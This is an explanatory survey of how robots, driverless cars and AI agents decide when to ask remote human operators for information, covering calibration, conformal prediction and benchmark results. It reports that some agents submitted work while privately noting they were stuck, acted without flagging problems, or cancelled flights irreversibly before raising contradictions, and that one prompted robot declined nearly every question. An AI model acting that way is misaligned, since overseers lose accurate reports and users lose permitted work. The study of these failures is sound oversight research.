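# Machines that ask: how AI systems request information from remote human operators, and what this means for human control

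## What does it mean for a machine to seek information from its operator?

A machine seeks information from its operator when it detects that it lacks something it needs and sends a message, called a query, to get it. The operator is the person at the other end of the link who can inform, direct or stop the machine, and may be in the next building or on another planet. Engineers have built robots, driverless cars and software agents that send queries, mostly with little contact between the fields, so the practice has several names, including help-seeking, mixed-initiative interaction, clarification requests and remote assistance. Here, "asking" means sending a query and doesn't imply curiosity or understanding.

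For example, a rescue rover in a collapsed building might be heading to a room where someone may be trapped. Rubble may block the short passage to the room, but a longer detour is open. The operator stands outside, watches the rover's camera feed, and is better than the rover's software at judging rubble from a picture. The rover can try the passage, take the detour, or ask the operator first, but asking takes time that the trapped person may not have. How to weigh that delay is a separate calculation.

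### The query cycle

Suppose the rover asks. Its camera and range sensor show something filling half the passage. The software estimates how likely the passage is to be open, and the gap arises because the estimate is too close to 50% to settle the route. The rover then composes a query, such as a camera frame with the question of whether it can get through, and sends it out of the building over the data link. The operator has to notice the query, look at the frame and decide. The answer comes back over the same link, and the rover acts on it. Once the rover moves, its sensors return a new picture and the cycle can start again.

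An operator's answer need not be a command. In February 2026, United States senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how their remote staff work. The truck company Aurora replied that its trucks follow a suggestion only if and when they can find a safe way to do so (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility replied that its driving software can reject, adjust or delay what the remote agent suggests. In these designs, the vehicle treats the answer as one more input and checks it against its own sensors.

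In one older design, the machine finishes a step and then waits for a person to command the next one. In another, it streams video and sensor readings continuously, and the person watching has to spot trouble. In both, the person has to realise that something is missing. A machine that asks does this itself, which frees the person to do other things but also creates a new way to fail. If the rover's software wrongly classifies the passage as clear, it sends nothing, and the operator has no reason to look. This is a missed question, where the machine acted when it should have asked. The opposite error is a needless question, one whose answer could not have improved what the machine did.

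An experiment with a simulated search-and-rescue robot comes close to the rover's situation. In *Plan or not* (2014), 19 volunteers each worked with a robot that had 20 minutes to count casualties in as many rooms as possible. Some doors were stuck, and after a minute the volunteers learned which ones, but the robot did not. The volunteers saw the building only through the robot's camera and had to solve puzzles on paper at the same time. After every action the robot beeped and listed possible next steps. One version then waited until the volunteer chose. The other could plan for itself, and it highlighted the step it would take and took it after ten seconds unless the volunteer picked something else. Volunteers paired with the waiting robot reported no more rooms than the planning robot did when it worked alone, with nobody to tell it about the doors. The sample was small and made up of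 students, the comparison used only three solo runs, and the planning robot offered a chance to intervene more than it asked a question. Still, the result suggests that waiting for a busy person can greatly slow a robot's work.

### Four kinds of request

Machines ask for different kinds of things, and the differences matter. Some requests are for a fact about the world, such as whether a passage is blocked. The operator's answer may be right or wrong, and the rover could in principle check it by driving up to the rubble. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the robotaxi company's remote staff answer requests of this kind, some as simple as whether a passenger is still in the car.

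A request for a preference or goal has no such check. Whether the rover should risk getting stuck to arrive sooner depends on what the people in charge want, so no sensor reading can settle it. Around 2000, Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur built a robot that asked its users questions of this type, including what its temperature limit should be after a simulated rise in heat. *Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) reports that one user raised the limit a little and expected another question later, while a second set it very high so that the robot would leave her alone. Both had heard that the robot would only suggest values it rated as safe.

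A machine that requests permission already has a plan but lacks the authority to carry it out. May Mobility's vehicles propose driving choices that may take them outside their pre-approved behaviour, and remote agents approve those choices. Motional's letter describes a similar exchange in which the car stops and sends the agent information about its situation and a proposed plan. The agent then approves the plan or suggests another path.

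In the last kind of request, the machine asks the person to take over all or part of the task rather than provide information. Tesla's letter describes this as a final resort. Its remote staff can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits the car to 10 mph.

The wording of a query does not always show which kind it is. Fong's robot sent "Can I drive through?" with a camera image. This reads like a request for permission, but the robot needed a judgement about whether the gap was passable. An operator who takes it as a request for permission may say yes because nothing forbids driving through, and the robot may then treat the yes as a report that the gap is passable.

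### The data link

The data link is the channel between machine and operator, and three of its properties affect every message it carries. The first is latency, the time a message takes to arrive. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A question and its answer take about twice as long, because messages must travel in both directions. Between Earth and Mars, a radio round trip takes many minutes, and engineering cannot shorten it because the signal already travels at the speed of light.

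Latency measures network delay and excludes the time a person takes to respond. According to Waymo's letter, the average time from a request to the delivery of advice is a matter of seconds, including the time the human agent needs to look and respond. The network accounts for a fraction of a second of that, so on a good link most of the wait is the time the agent takes.

Capacity is how much data the link can carry per second. A yes-or-no answer needs almost none, but live video from several cameras needs a great deal, so a link that easily carries the operator's answers may have trouble carrying the video sent with the machine's questions. Latency can also differ by direction. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' replies, gives Motional's latency as 300 milliseconds from vehicle to agent and 80 milliseconds in the other direction.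 The report doesn't explain the difference, but the camera images travel in the slower direction.

Availability is the share of time the link works at all. A concrete ceiling can cut off the rescue rover, and a tunnel can cut off a car. Designers therefore give the machine a fallback, which is what it does if no answer comes in time. Motional's cars, for example, come to a controlled stop.

### In the loop, on the loop

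Writers on automation, particularly autonomous weapons, describe a person as "in the loop" when the machine cannot carry out a step until that person acts, and "on the loop" when the machine carries on by itself while the person watches and can step in. In *Plan or not*, the volunteer was in the loop with the robot that would not continue without an answer, and on the loop with the robot that took silence as consent and moved on after ten seconds.

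A machine that asks for information can move its operator from monitoring to taking part in a decision. Zoox's letter says that its remote staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car sends them a request. Whether a person takes part in a given decision then depends on whether the car's software detects a gap in its information, so the software's ability to detect gaps affects human control.

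Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough information, time and power over a system that its acts reflect their judgement and are their responsibility. The phrase became common in debates over autonomous weapons, and theorists disagree about what would satisfy the requirement.

### From a Mars rover to a robot with questions

Paterson and Fehling (1992), in *Decision Methods for Adaptive Task-Sharing in Associate Systems*, described an early, detailed design for a "Mars Rover Manager's Associate", a program meant to run on a satellite orbiting Mars and manage a small fleet of rovers for mission control on Earth. In their example, a rover reaches the edge of a field of rocks. It can cross, perhaps slowly, or go around, but the satellite maps are too coarse to show how large the rocks are. The associate can have the rover process an image of the field, or it can send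 the image to Earth for people to interpret.

Paterson and Fehling treated this as two linked decisions: whether to consult, and then how far to deviate. Their model included estimates of how well the software reads such images, how well people read them, and how long a consultation would take. A signal's round trip would take 10 to 45 minutes, depending on the planets' positions, and people on Earth would need more time to study the picture. Waiting would also use up the rovers' working life of two to five years, because their generators would give off heat whether or not the rovers moved. The goal was to reach the next site in the least total time. Depending on the starting beliefs, the model's solution was sometimes to consult Earth and sometimes to go ahead alone. The model ran on a Macintosh with numbers its designers supplied, so it demonstrates a method but is little guide to how often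 a real rover should consult Earth.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied similar reasoning to office software in 1999. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* concerns systems in which either the person or the program may start the next step. One of its twelve design principles is that the program should use dialogue to resolve important uncertainties, while taking into account the disruption of bothering someone needlessly. His test system, LookOut, read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. In between, it asked the user, and if no reply came, it withdrew after a delay that depended on the same probability. This is a very clear example of a request for a goal, since only the user knows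 whether they want the meeting. The user was also sitting at the computer, so LookOut didn't need a communication link to reach them.

In *Collaborative Control*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (1999) proposed that a remotely operated robot should make requests of its human operator and treat the operator as an imprecise and limited source of information, much like any other noisy module. Fong (2002) contrasted this with robots "merely waiting for (or blindly executing) human commands".

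In the 2003 study, eight volunteers each spent about an hour driving a small robot around a cluttered laboratory from a handheld computer. A light blinked when the robot had a question. Novices said the dialogue helped them understand what the robot was having trouble with. Others missed the light, and some questions expired before anyone read them. One man, after several questions in quick succession, ignored the robot until it would not move without an answer. Another remarked, "The robot seems to decide how to use me." The researchers triggered some of the questions artificially and did not compare the system with ordinary remote driving, so the study does not show whether asking improved the driving. It does show, as Fong and colleagues concluded, that people stop cooperating when the robot asks too often.

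In related work, a person decided beforehand what a machine had to ask about. *Human Directability of Agents* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes a framework in which a supervisor sets policies while software agents are running. These policies vary how much the agents decide without human intervention, which is called adjustable autonomy.

### Driverless cars and coding agents

Asking has since become routine in commercial driverless vehicles. In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice or information to a machine that keeps control of its own movement. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to the industry standard SAE J3016, which separates it from remote driving, where a distant person does some or all of the driving in real time. The distinction affects a car's level on the standard's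 automation scale. A level 4 car needs no human driver within set conditions, and it stays at level 4 while it receives advice. If a person has to drive it remotely, Bogdoll and colleagues count it as dropping to level 1 or 2, where the system only supports a driver.

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The agents answer requests and return to a common pool rather than watching the cars continuously. According to Waymo's letter, the cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed, as an extra safeguard, and they resolve the "vast majority" of requests on their own before an agent replies. If so, a count of requests would overstate how much the cars depend on people.

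Outsiders cannot check this because all seven companies declined to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff step in. Motional said that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, but the total number of interactions could still have risen. The office's report also casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars disregard bad advice. It cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. At the end of March 2026, Markey was urging federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

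Coding agents, a newer case, are programs built around a language model that edit files and run commands for a software developer. Many of them ask for permission before running a command that could delete data or reach outside the project, and wait for approval. They may also ask the developer to clarify the goal when an instruction has two possible readings. Developers can often approve whole classes of command in advance, which is a form of adjustable autonomy. The developer's absence matters much more here than network delay. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight may find in the morning that it stopped to ask a question ten minutes after they left.

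## How does a machine notice that it lacks something it needs?

A coding agent that stops overnight to ask a question has at least noticed that something is missing. If it had guessed instead, the developer would have found finished work in the morning with no sign of the guess. A machine has to notice that something is missing before it can decide whether a question is worth asking, word it and use the reply.

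### Gaps in the world, the instructions and the machine

A machine may lack information about the world, such as whether rubble fills the rover's passage, or about what the operator wants, as when it is told to "check the room at the end" and there are two doors. It can also lack competence at the task. The rover's software may misread pictures of rubble half the time, and the machine can learn this only from a record of how often it has been right, not from its sensors or instructions.

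People often leave gaps in their questions. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, showed 50 volunteers videos of indoor scenes and had them write 500 questions for a robot. Of these, 32.4% lacked the context needed for an answer. Wu and colleagues sorted such questions into five types. "What's the area of the bedroom?" requires a fact that the images don't contain. "What is on the white cabinet?" is unclear in a room with several white cabinets, and "Is the painting on the wall beautiful?" depends on taste, so both require information about the person. A robot that can look but not open things can't answer a question about the contents of a closed box. The last type rests on a false assumption, such as a question about the teddy bear on the bed when there isn't one there.

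A machine can easily mistake a limit in its own ability for a problem in its surroundings. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) separated the two by making a simulated robot arm fail for causes they had chosen in advance. An object could slip from the gripper because the grip was too weak, the object was too heavy or its surface was too slippery. A small program trained on force readings from the wrist and gripper identified the right cause 98.6% of the time. The best program trained on camera images was right about 55% of the time, partly because the simulator's images do not show weight or friction.

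Pathak and Krishna then gave the camera images to six openly available vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and produce text. When the models had to pick a cause, none was right more than 34% of the time, while always naming the most common cause would have scored 40%. The arm's own sensor data contained the answer, but a better program's ability to read it doesn't help a robot that runs a different one. Whether to ask depends on the accuracy of the model in charge. When Pathak and Krishna wrote the force readings out as ten lines of text, four of the six models scored above 40%, and the best reached 54%. So a machine can sometimes get some of the information it lacks from its own sensors before it interrupts anyone.

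### Confidence scores

A machine usually detects a gap by giving each possible answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, and it asks a human operator when the highest score is too low. The scores are useful to the extent that they are calibrated, which means that they match how often the machine is right. Of all the claims it makes at 80% confidence, 80% should be true. If only half are, a rule such as "act above 75%" lets through far more errors than its designer intended.

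Language models offer several such numbers, and Pathak and Krishna recorded three: the confidence each model stated from 0 to 100, the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, and how often it gave the same answer over five runs. The stated confidence was nearly uninformative. One model gave 50 for every slipped object, and another gave 100 every time, even when its answer was "cannot be determined". Once the models had the force readings and could diagnose some failures, one of them, Pixtral, tended to state higher confidence when its diagnosis was wrong. The probability Pixtral assigned to its answer had a correlation of 0.50 with being right, and was the only informative score in the study.

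A model's probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, and that depends partly on things unrelated to the truth, such as the order of the answer options. When "cannot be determined" was last in the list, the model Qwen2.5-VL chose it for every slipped object, and would have looked cautious in this version alone. When Pathak and Krishna moved it to the top, the model chose it in only 3–6% of cases, and in 33 of 35 cases it picked the second option.

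Engineers can correct overconfident scores after training. A common method, temperature scaling, rescales all the scores by one factor, chosen so that confidence on held-out cases matches how often the model is right. Pathak and Krishna applied it to their image classifier and brought its average confidence to 57%, close to its accuracy of 55%. Calibration alone is not enough to decide when to ask. A classifier that is right 55% of the time could assign 55% confidence to every case and be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not show which cases call for a question.

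### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns confidence scores, even bad ones, into a rule for when to ask, with a known error rate. It needs a set of calibration cases for which people have recorded the right option.

1. Run the software on each of the n calibration cases and compute a score: 1 minus the confidence it gave to the right option. A low score means that the software favoured the right option.
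2. Choose a tolerable error rate, ε. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
3. In a new case, compute 1 minus the confidence for every option and keep each option whose result is no higher than the threshold.
4. If one option remains, act on it. If more than one remains, ask.

With 99 calibration cases and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.70. The rover then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.30. If it gives 0.48 to the passage, 0.41 to the detour and 0.11 to turning back, two options remain and it asks the operator to choose between them. If it gives the passage 0.85, it keeps only the passage and drives on.

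The method guarantees that the right option will be among those kept at least 90% of the time. This is because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places lie at or below the threshold. The guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores raise the threshold, so the machine keeps more options and asks more often. With too few calibration cases, the method can't rule out any options. For example, with 8 cases and ε = 0.1, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the machine has to keep every option.

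The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. A rover calibrated in dry, well-lit drills may enter a building full of smoke with the same threshold. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so errors can be concentrated in the cases where the rover doesn't ask for help. Suppose that out of 100 cases, the rover asks in 60 and acts without asking in 40. A 10% error rate allows ten cases in which it discarded the right option, and all ten could be among those 40. A quarter of its unassisted decisions would then be wrong, even though the overall error rate was still within the guaranteed 10%.

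### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this method to robots that plan with a language model, and they say they were the first to do so. In their standard example, a robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. Their system, KnowNo, has the language model write four candidate next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then picks an option by its letter, and the probability of each letter serves as the confidence score. Scoring letters instead of full sentences removes a bias against long descriptions. A model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for the successive pieces of text, so a longer sentence tends to score lower even when it describes a good plan.

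KnowNo asks for help unless exactly one option survives, so it also asks when none does. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases, which took people 1.5 to 4 hours to label. They made the threshold slightly stricter so that the guarantee would very probably hold for that particular set.

In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent draws from one source. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole tasks. They scored each task by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, then applied the resulting threshold at every step.

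In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which were in its instructions. Using KnowNo, it succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%. It relied heavily on the person, asking at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, though the task withheld information on purpose. A simpler method, which added up the confidence of the top options until they reached a set total, asked at 72% of steps for a similar success rate. Without help, the robot succeeded in 38% of trials.

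The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot's arm can carry it out, so in a test in an office kitchen the robot arrived at a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The method also assumes that the person answers faithfully and that the text given to the model lists the relevant objects. If the camera software misses the metal bowl, the text lists only one bowl and the model detects no ambiguity. Ren and colleagues also tried a weaker language model, GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last letters in the list, whatever options they stood for. It still chose correct plans at the target rate, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the original model.

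Pathak and Krishna point out that KnowNo does not account for the burden of asking a question, and they describe two newer systems that do, *Ask When It Pays* and *ESearch-R1*. They also propose a simpler way to detect a gap in competence. They would measure how often the model is right on each type of failure, using cases set aside for the purpose, and use that accuracy instead of the model's confidence to decide when it should ask. Their measurements used only 25 cases per type, so each figure could be off by about ten percentage points.

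### How often software agents notice a planted gap

Researchers can test whether a machine notices gaps by removing something a task requires and seeing whether the machine asks for it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) did this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 tasks, half of them programming tasks in large codebases and half database queries. Each task contained three to five gaps, 1,131 in all. Some were missing values, such as the time limit in a request to count "quick pit stops". Others were ambiguous phrases or contradictory instructions. Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or by a lucky guess.

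The agents could question a simulated person, a language model that held the missing answers and revealed each one only when asked specifically about it. Trinh and colleagues then measured recall, the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that addressed a gap. An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has a recall of 80%, because it missed one gap, and a precision of 8%, because 46 of its questions were needless.

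| Model | Tasks solved with all information | Tasks solved when the agent had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database queries* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| *Programming* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
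| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |

The models could do most of these tasks when they had the facts. In programming, they asked about little more than a third of the gaps at best. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, but an attempt succeeded only if the agent closed every gap, so modest recall led to low success rates. The figures may slightly understate the models' precision, since the simulated person treated any question that wasn't about a planted gap as irrelevant.

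Most of the gaps were discovered only after work had begun, so a machine that checks for gaps only at the start will miss many of them. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database instructions but no access to the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

A system that detects a gap may also fail to ask about it. In 45% of the cases where Claude's work departed from what the task required, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models more often acted on a wrong belief and showed no sign of having noticed a problem. The operator receives no question in either case, but better detection would help the GPT models, while Claude needed to ask more reliably once it had detected a gap.

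Training can improve a model's ability to notice gaps. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each one that did not, and a final reward based on the share of gaps found. Recall and precision both rose on tasks outside the training set. Training only on database queries also improved the model's questions in programming, and vice versa. The test sets had only 30 tasks each. Every task contained gaps, so the results do not show whether the trained model would refrain from asking questions when nothing was missing.

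*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of tasks to test whether a model acts when it should and holds back when it shouldn't act. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes acting wrong, such as a file dated 2024 that the official register lists as 2025. A model gets credit for a pair only if it completes the unaltered task and holds back on the altered one, by refusing or asking. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and random guessing scores at most 25%.

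The 17 models were tested on 263 pairs of tasks, each with a sound version and an altered one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini completed 91% of the sound tasks and held back on 65% of the altered ones, while Claude completed 77% and held back on 79%. On average, the models completed 81% of the sound tasks and held back on 59% of the altered ones. A model that could complete the sound version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the altered version. The models were no more careful when a task would change something, such as by sending money, than when it only called for a report.

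In one group of tasks, the problem emerged only during the work. In 74% of the cases where a model failed to hold back, evidence of the problem had already appeared in its own results. Several models cancelled a flight and only then flagged that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, when it was too late to restore the ticket by asking a question.

### Robots that guess

Tests of models that plan for robots give lower figures. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) paired 1,250 photographs from robot datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot actions, held back on 16.5%.

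The models held back 41% of the time on average when an instruction named an object that was not in the picture, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction fitted several objects. GPT-5.4 picked one without asking in all 420 cases of the second kind. Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in robots that answer questions. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 86% of the questions whose answer was missing from the images but only 4% of those that fitted several objects. Overall, it caught 43% of unanswerable questions, while people caught 91%. Some choices made without asking would do no harm, because an operator who asks for "the wooden block" may be content with any wooden block in view, but a planner that never asks cannot tell when the choice matters.

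Longer reasoning did not help in Yeke and colleagues' test. GPT-5.4 Mini held back on 14% of instructions with no extended reasoning and on 10% at the highest setting. In the largest group of GPT-5.4's failures, the model settled on one plausible target and continued as if the instruction had named it.

When Yeke and colleagues told the planners that holding back was allowed and added examples, the rate at which Gemini Robotics held back rose from 18% to 94%. But every instruction in their set called for holding back, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%. Wu and colleagues mixed in an equal number of answerable questions. In their test, a similar prompt raised the share of unanswerable questions that one model caught from 29% to 76%, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 77% to 57%, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. With a more detailed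 prompt, a robot explorer called HM-EQA declined almost every question, answerable or not.

Extra training raised the share of unanswerable questions that one model caught from 27% to 83%, but a version that Wu and colleagues trained without any images did just as well. The training had taught the model which wordings tend to go with unanswerable questions. That is no use to a robot in a real building, where "What is on the white cabinet?" is answerable if there is only one cabinet.

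### What deployed agents do

Developers have published little about how often their agents stop to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is an exception. It draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including the coding agent Claude Code. According to a summary by the software vendor Cosmic, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. The comparison covers about 500,000 sessions, according to a chart caption that MarketNews reproduces.

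According to these numbers, a widely used agent does ask questions, and asks more on harder work. But they do not establish whether it asks at the right moments, because a count of questions includes needless ones and omits those it should have asked. The interruptions are better evidence. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* cites Anthropic's figure that 32% of interruptions came from people supplying missing technical context. In at least some of those cases, the agent presumably lacked something it needed and had not asked for it, and a person happened to be watching.

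### Auditing the silent cases

To find out how often a machine fails to ask when it should, an operator has to examine the decisions it made without asking. The machine must log every decision, along with the evidence it had. A reviewer then draws a random sample of the decisions made without asking and judges whether the machine should have asked in each case.

Suppose a fleet of rovers makes 10,000 decisions without asking, and reviewers check 300 of them and find six missed questions. That is 2%, which suggests about 200 missed questions in all, though with sampling error the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 430. Suppose also that the rovers sent 500 queries, of which 100 were needless. Their precision, the share of queries that were needed, is then 80%. They asked on 400 of the roughly 600 occasions that called for a question, a recall of 67%, though sampling error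 allows anything from 48% to 82%. Even if the reviewers had found no missed questions among the 300, there could still be about 100 among the 10,000 decisions.

Reviewers should judge each case before they learn how it turned out, because the outcome can mislead them. A rover may get through a passage by guessing when it should have asked, or get stuck even though it was right to ask. Reviewers also need to know what the operator wanted, which the sensor logs don't contain. It makes sense to focus on decisions with low confidence or high stakes, but the sample must also include confident ones, because a machine that hasn't noticed it lacks something often reports high confidence. If reviewers check some kinds of decision more heavily than others, they have to weight the results to match how common each kind is.

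A reviewer can also learn from the log why the machine didn't ask a question when it should have. In most of the late failures that Liu and colleagues examined, evidence of the problem was already in the machine's records, but the software failed to act on it. If the evidence is absent, the machine may need another sensor or an instruction to look further before it commits to a decision.

Needless questions are easier to find because every query leaves a record. Engineers can replay the case with each answer the operator might have given. If the machine would have done the same thing every time, the question could not have helped. Comparing the machine's plan before and after the actual reply is quicker but less reliable, because even if that reply confirmed the plan, a different one might have changed it. Waymo's statement that its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers has the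 same weakness, since a car that found a way to proceed might still have acted differently if an agent had answered.

Operators can also plant gaps in live work, much as Trinh and colleagues did in their tests, and count how many produce a query. This measures recall directly and needs far fewer reviews, but it covers only the kinds of gap that someone thought to plant.

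## When is a question worth the cost of asking?

A machine that detects a gap in its information should not always ask about it. Waiting for an answer may do more harm than a wrong guess, or the answer may not change what the machine does. Decision theory gives a way to estimate the value of an answer before anyone gives it.

### What an answer is worth

A machine should ask a question if the value of the information exceeds the cost of asking, which includes interrupting the operator and waiting for the reply. The value of information is the expected loss from taking the best action now, minus the expected loss from acting after hearing the answer. Expected loss is the average loss across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to language-model agents and credit the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961)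 and Howard (1966).

In symbols, with *a* for an action, *y* for an answer and E for an average:

value = min over *a* of E[loss(*a*)] − E over *y* of { min over *a* of E[loss(*a*) given *y*] }

The term to the left of the minus sign covers the case where the machine chooses its action before it receives the answer. The term to the right covers the case where it chooses afterward, so it can take a different action for each reply.

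Suppose the rescue rover's software estimates a 0.7 probability that the passage is clear. Entering the passage adds no delay if it is clear, but adds 100 minutes if it is blocked, because the rover has to free itself and turn back. The detour adds 20 minutes.

1. Without asking, entering the passage loses 0.3 × 100 = 30 minutes on average and the detour loses 20. The detour is the better choice.
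2. With a perfect answer, the rover enters when the passage is clear and takes the detour otherwise. Its expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, so the answer is worth 20 − 6 = 14.
3. An operator who is right 90% of the time says "clear" in 66% of cases, and in 3% of all cases this is wrong and the rover gets stuck. That adds 0.03 × 100 = 3 minutes. In the other 34% of cases the rover takes the detour, which adds 6.8. The expected loss is 9.8 minutes, so the answer is worth 10.2.
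4. If asking costs 6 minutes, the net gain is 4.2 and the rover should ask.

The value of an answer can't be negative, because the machine can always ignore it. Any harm from asking comes from the cost of the question or from bad use of the answer.

### Why uncertainty is a poor trigger

The operator's answer saves the most time when the two routes' expected losses are closest. That point depends on how much time each mistake would lose as well as on the odds, so it can differ from 50%, where the rover is least certain. With these figures, the routes tie when the rover's estimate is 80%, with an expected loss of 20 minutes each, and the answer saves 12.8 minutes on average. At 50%, the answer cuts the expected loss from 20 minutes to 15, but asking takes 6 minutes, so the rover would lose a minute on average by asking.

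The rover should ask this operator when the chance that the passage is clear is between about 54% and 89%. Below that range it should take the detour, and above it, it should enter the passage. LookOut, Horvitz's email assistant, also asked when the probability fell in a middle range.

A question is worth nothing if no answer would change the machine's choice, however uncertain the machine is. Suppose the operator is right only 60% of the time. After a reply of "clear", there is still a 22% chance that the passage is blocked, so entering would delay the rover by 22 minutes on average. The rover would therefore take the detour whatever the operator said.

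Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a test around this point in *From Questions to Decisions*. In each of its 43 planning tasks, a simulated operator has facts that the agent lacks, and an optimisation program computes whether each fact changes the best plan. In one task, the agent schedules rides for two vehicles. The best routes change if vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. The fact that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 sounds just as important, but it doesn't change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call this kind of look-alike fact a twin.

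Even bad news can be worth nothing to an agent, because it may not change what the agent should do. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so asking about the price wouldn't improve the agent's decision.

Language models were poor at telling the two kinds of fact apart. The models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of the twins. On the 17 larger tasks in the main group, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model in the test, asked about 11 questions per task on these larger tasks but learned only 37% of the facts that changed the plan. On a scale from 0 (the best plan) to 1 (a plan that cannot work), its first plans averaged 0.03 when it had every fact from the start and 0.60 when it had to ask.

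The value of an answer also depends on what the machine can do with it. *CLEAT* (2026), which describes a way to train agents to ask questions, points out that the more informative of two questions may help less with the task, even when both answers are reliable and free. Engineers therefore have to estimate an answer's value for the particular machine that will act on it.

### When one decision leads to another

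The calculation so far covers only one step ahead, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose there are two piles of rubble in the passage. Each has an even chance of being passable, independently of the other, and the rover loses 100 minutes if either one stops it. A perfectly reliable operator can judge one pile per question, and each question takes one minute.

Learning that one pile is passable leaves a 50% chance of getting stuck at the other, so the rover would still take the detour. Each question is therefore worth nothing by itself, and a rover that looks only one question ahead asks neither. But there is a 25% chance that both piles are passable, and knowing this would let the rover skip the 20-minute detour, saving 5 minutes on average. Asking would take only 1.5 minutes on average, because the rover needs to ask about the second pile only if the first is passable.

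Tang and colleagues found the same effect in their ride-scheduling task. They measured a fact's worth by how far the safest plan could fall short of the best one, in the worst case rather than on average, if the agent didn't know that fact. Not knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference to an agent that knew only the records, but it could leave an agent that knew all the other missing facts with a plan 14% short of the best. When the unknown fact was the return time of vehicle 1, the possible shortfall was 35% for the agent that knew only the records and less than 1% for the agent that knew all the other missing facts.

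A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical description of a series of decisions by a machine that can't see everything that matters. *How to be Helpful?* (2017), on robots that work alongside people, lists its seven parts:

- the possible states of the world, such as where the rover is and whether the passage is clear
- the actions, such as driving, looking closer or asking
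- the probability that each action turns one state into another
- the observations, such as a camera reading or the operator's reply
- the probability of each observation in each state
- the reward or cost of each action in each state
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Partially observable" means that the rover gets observations but never observes the state directly. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the model doesn't need to include how the rover got there.

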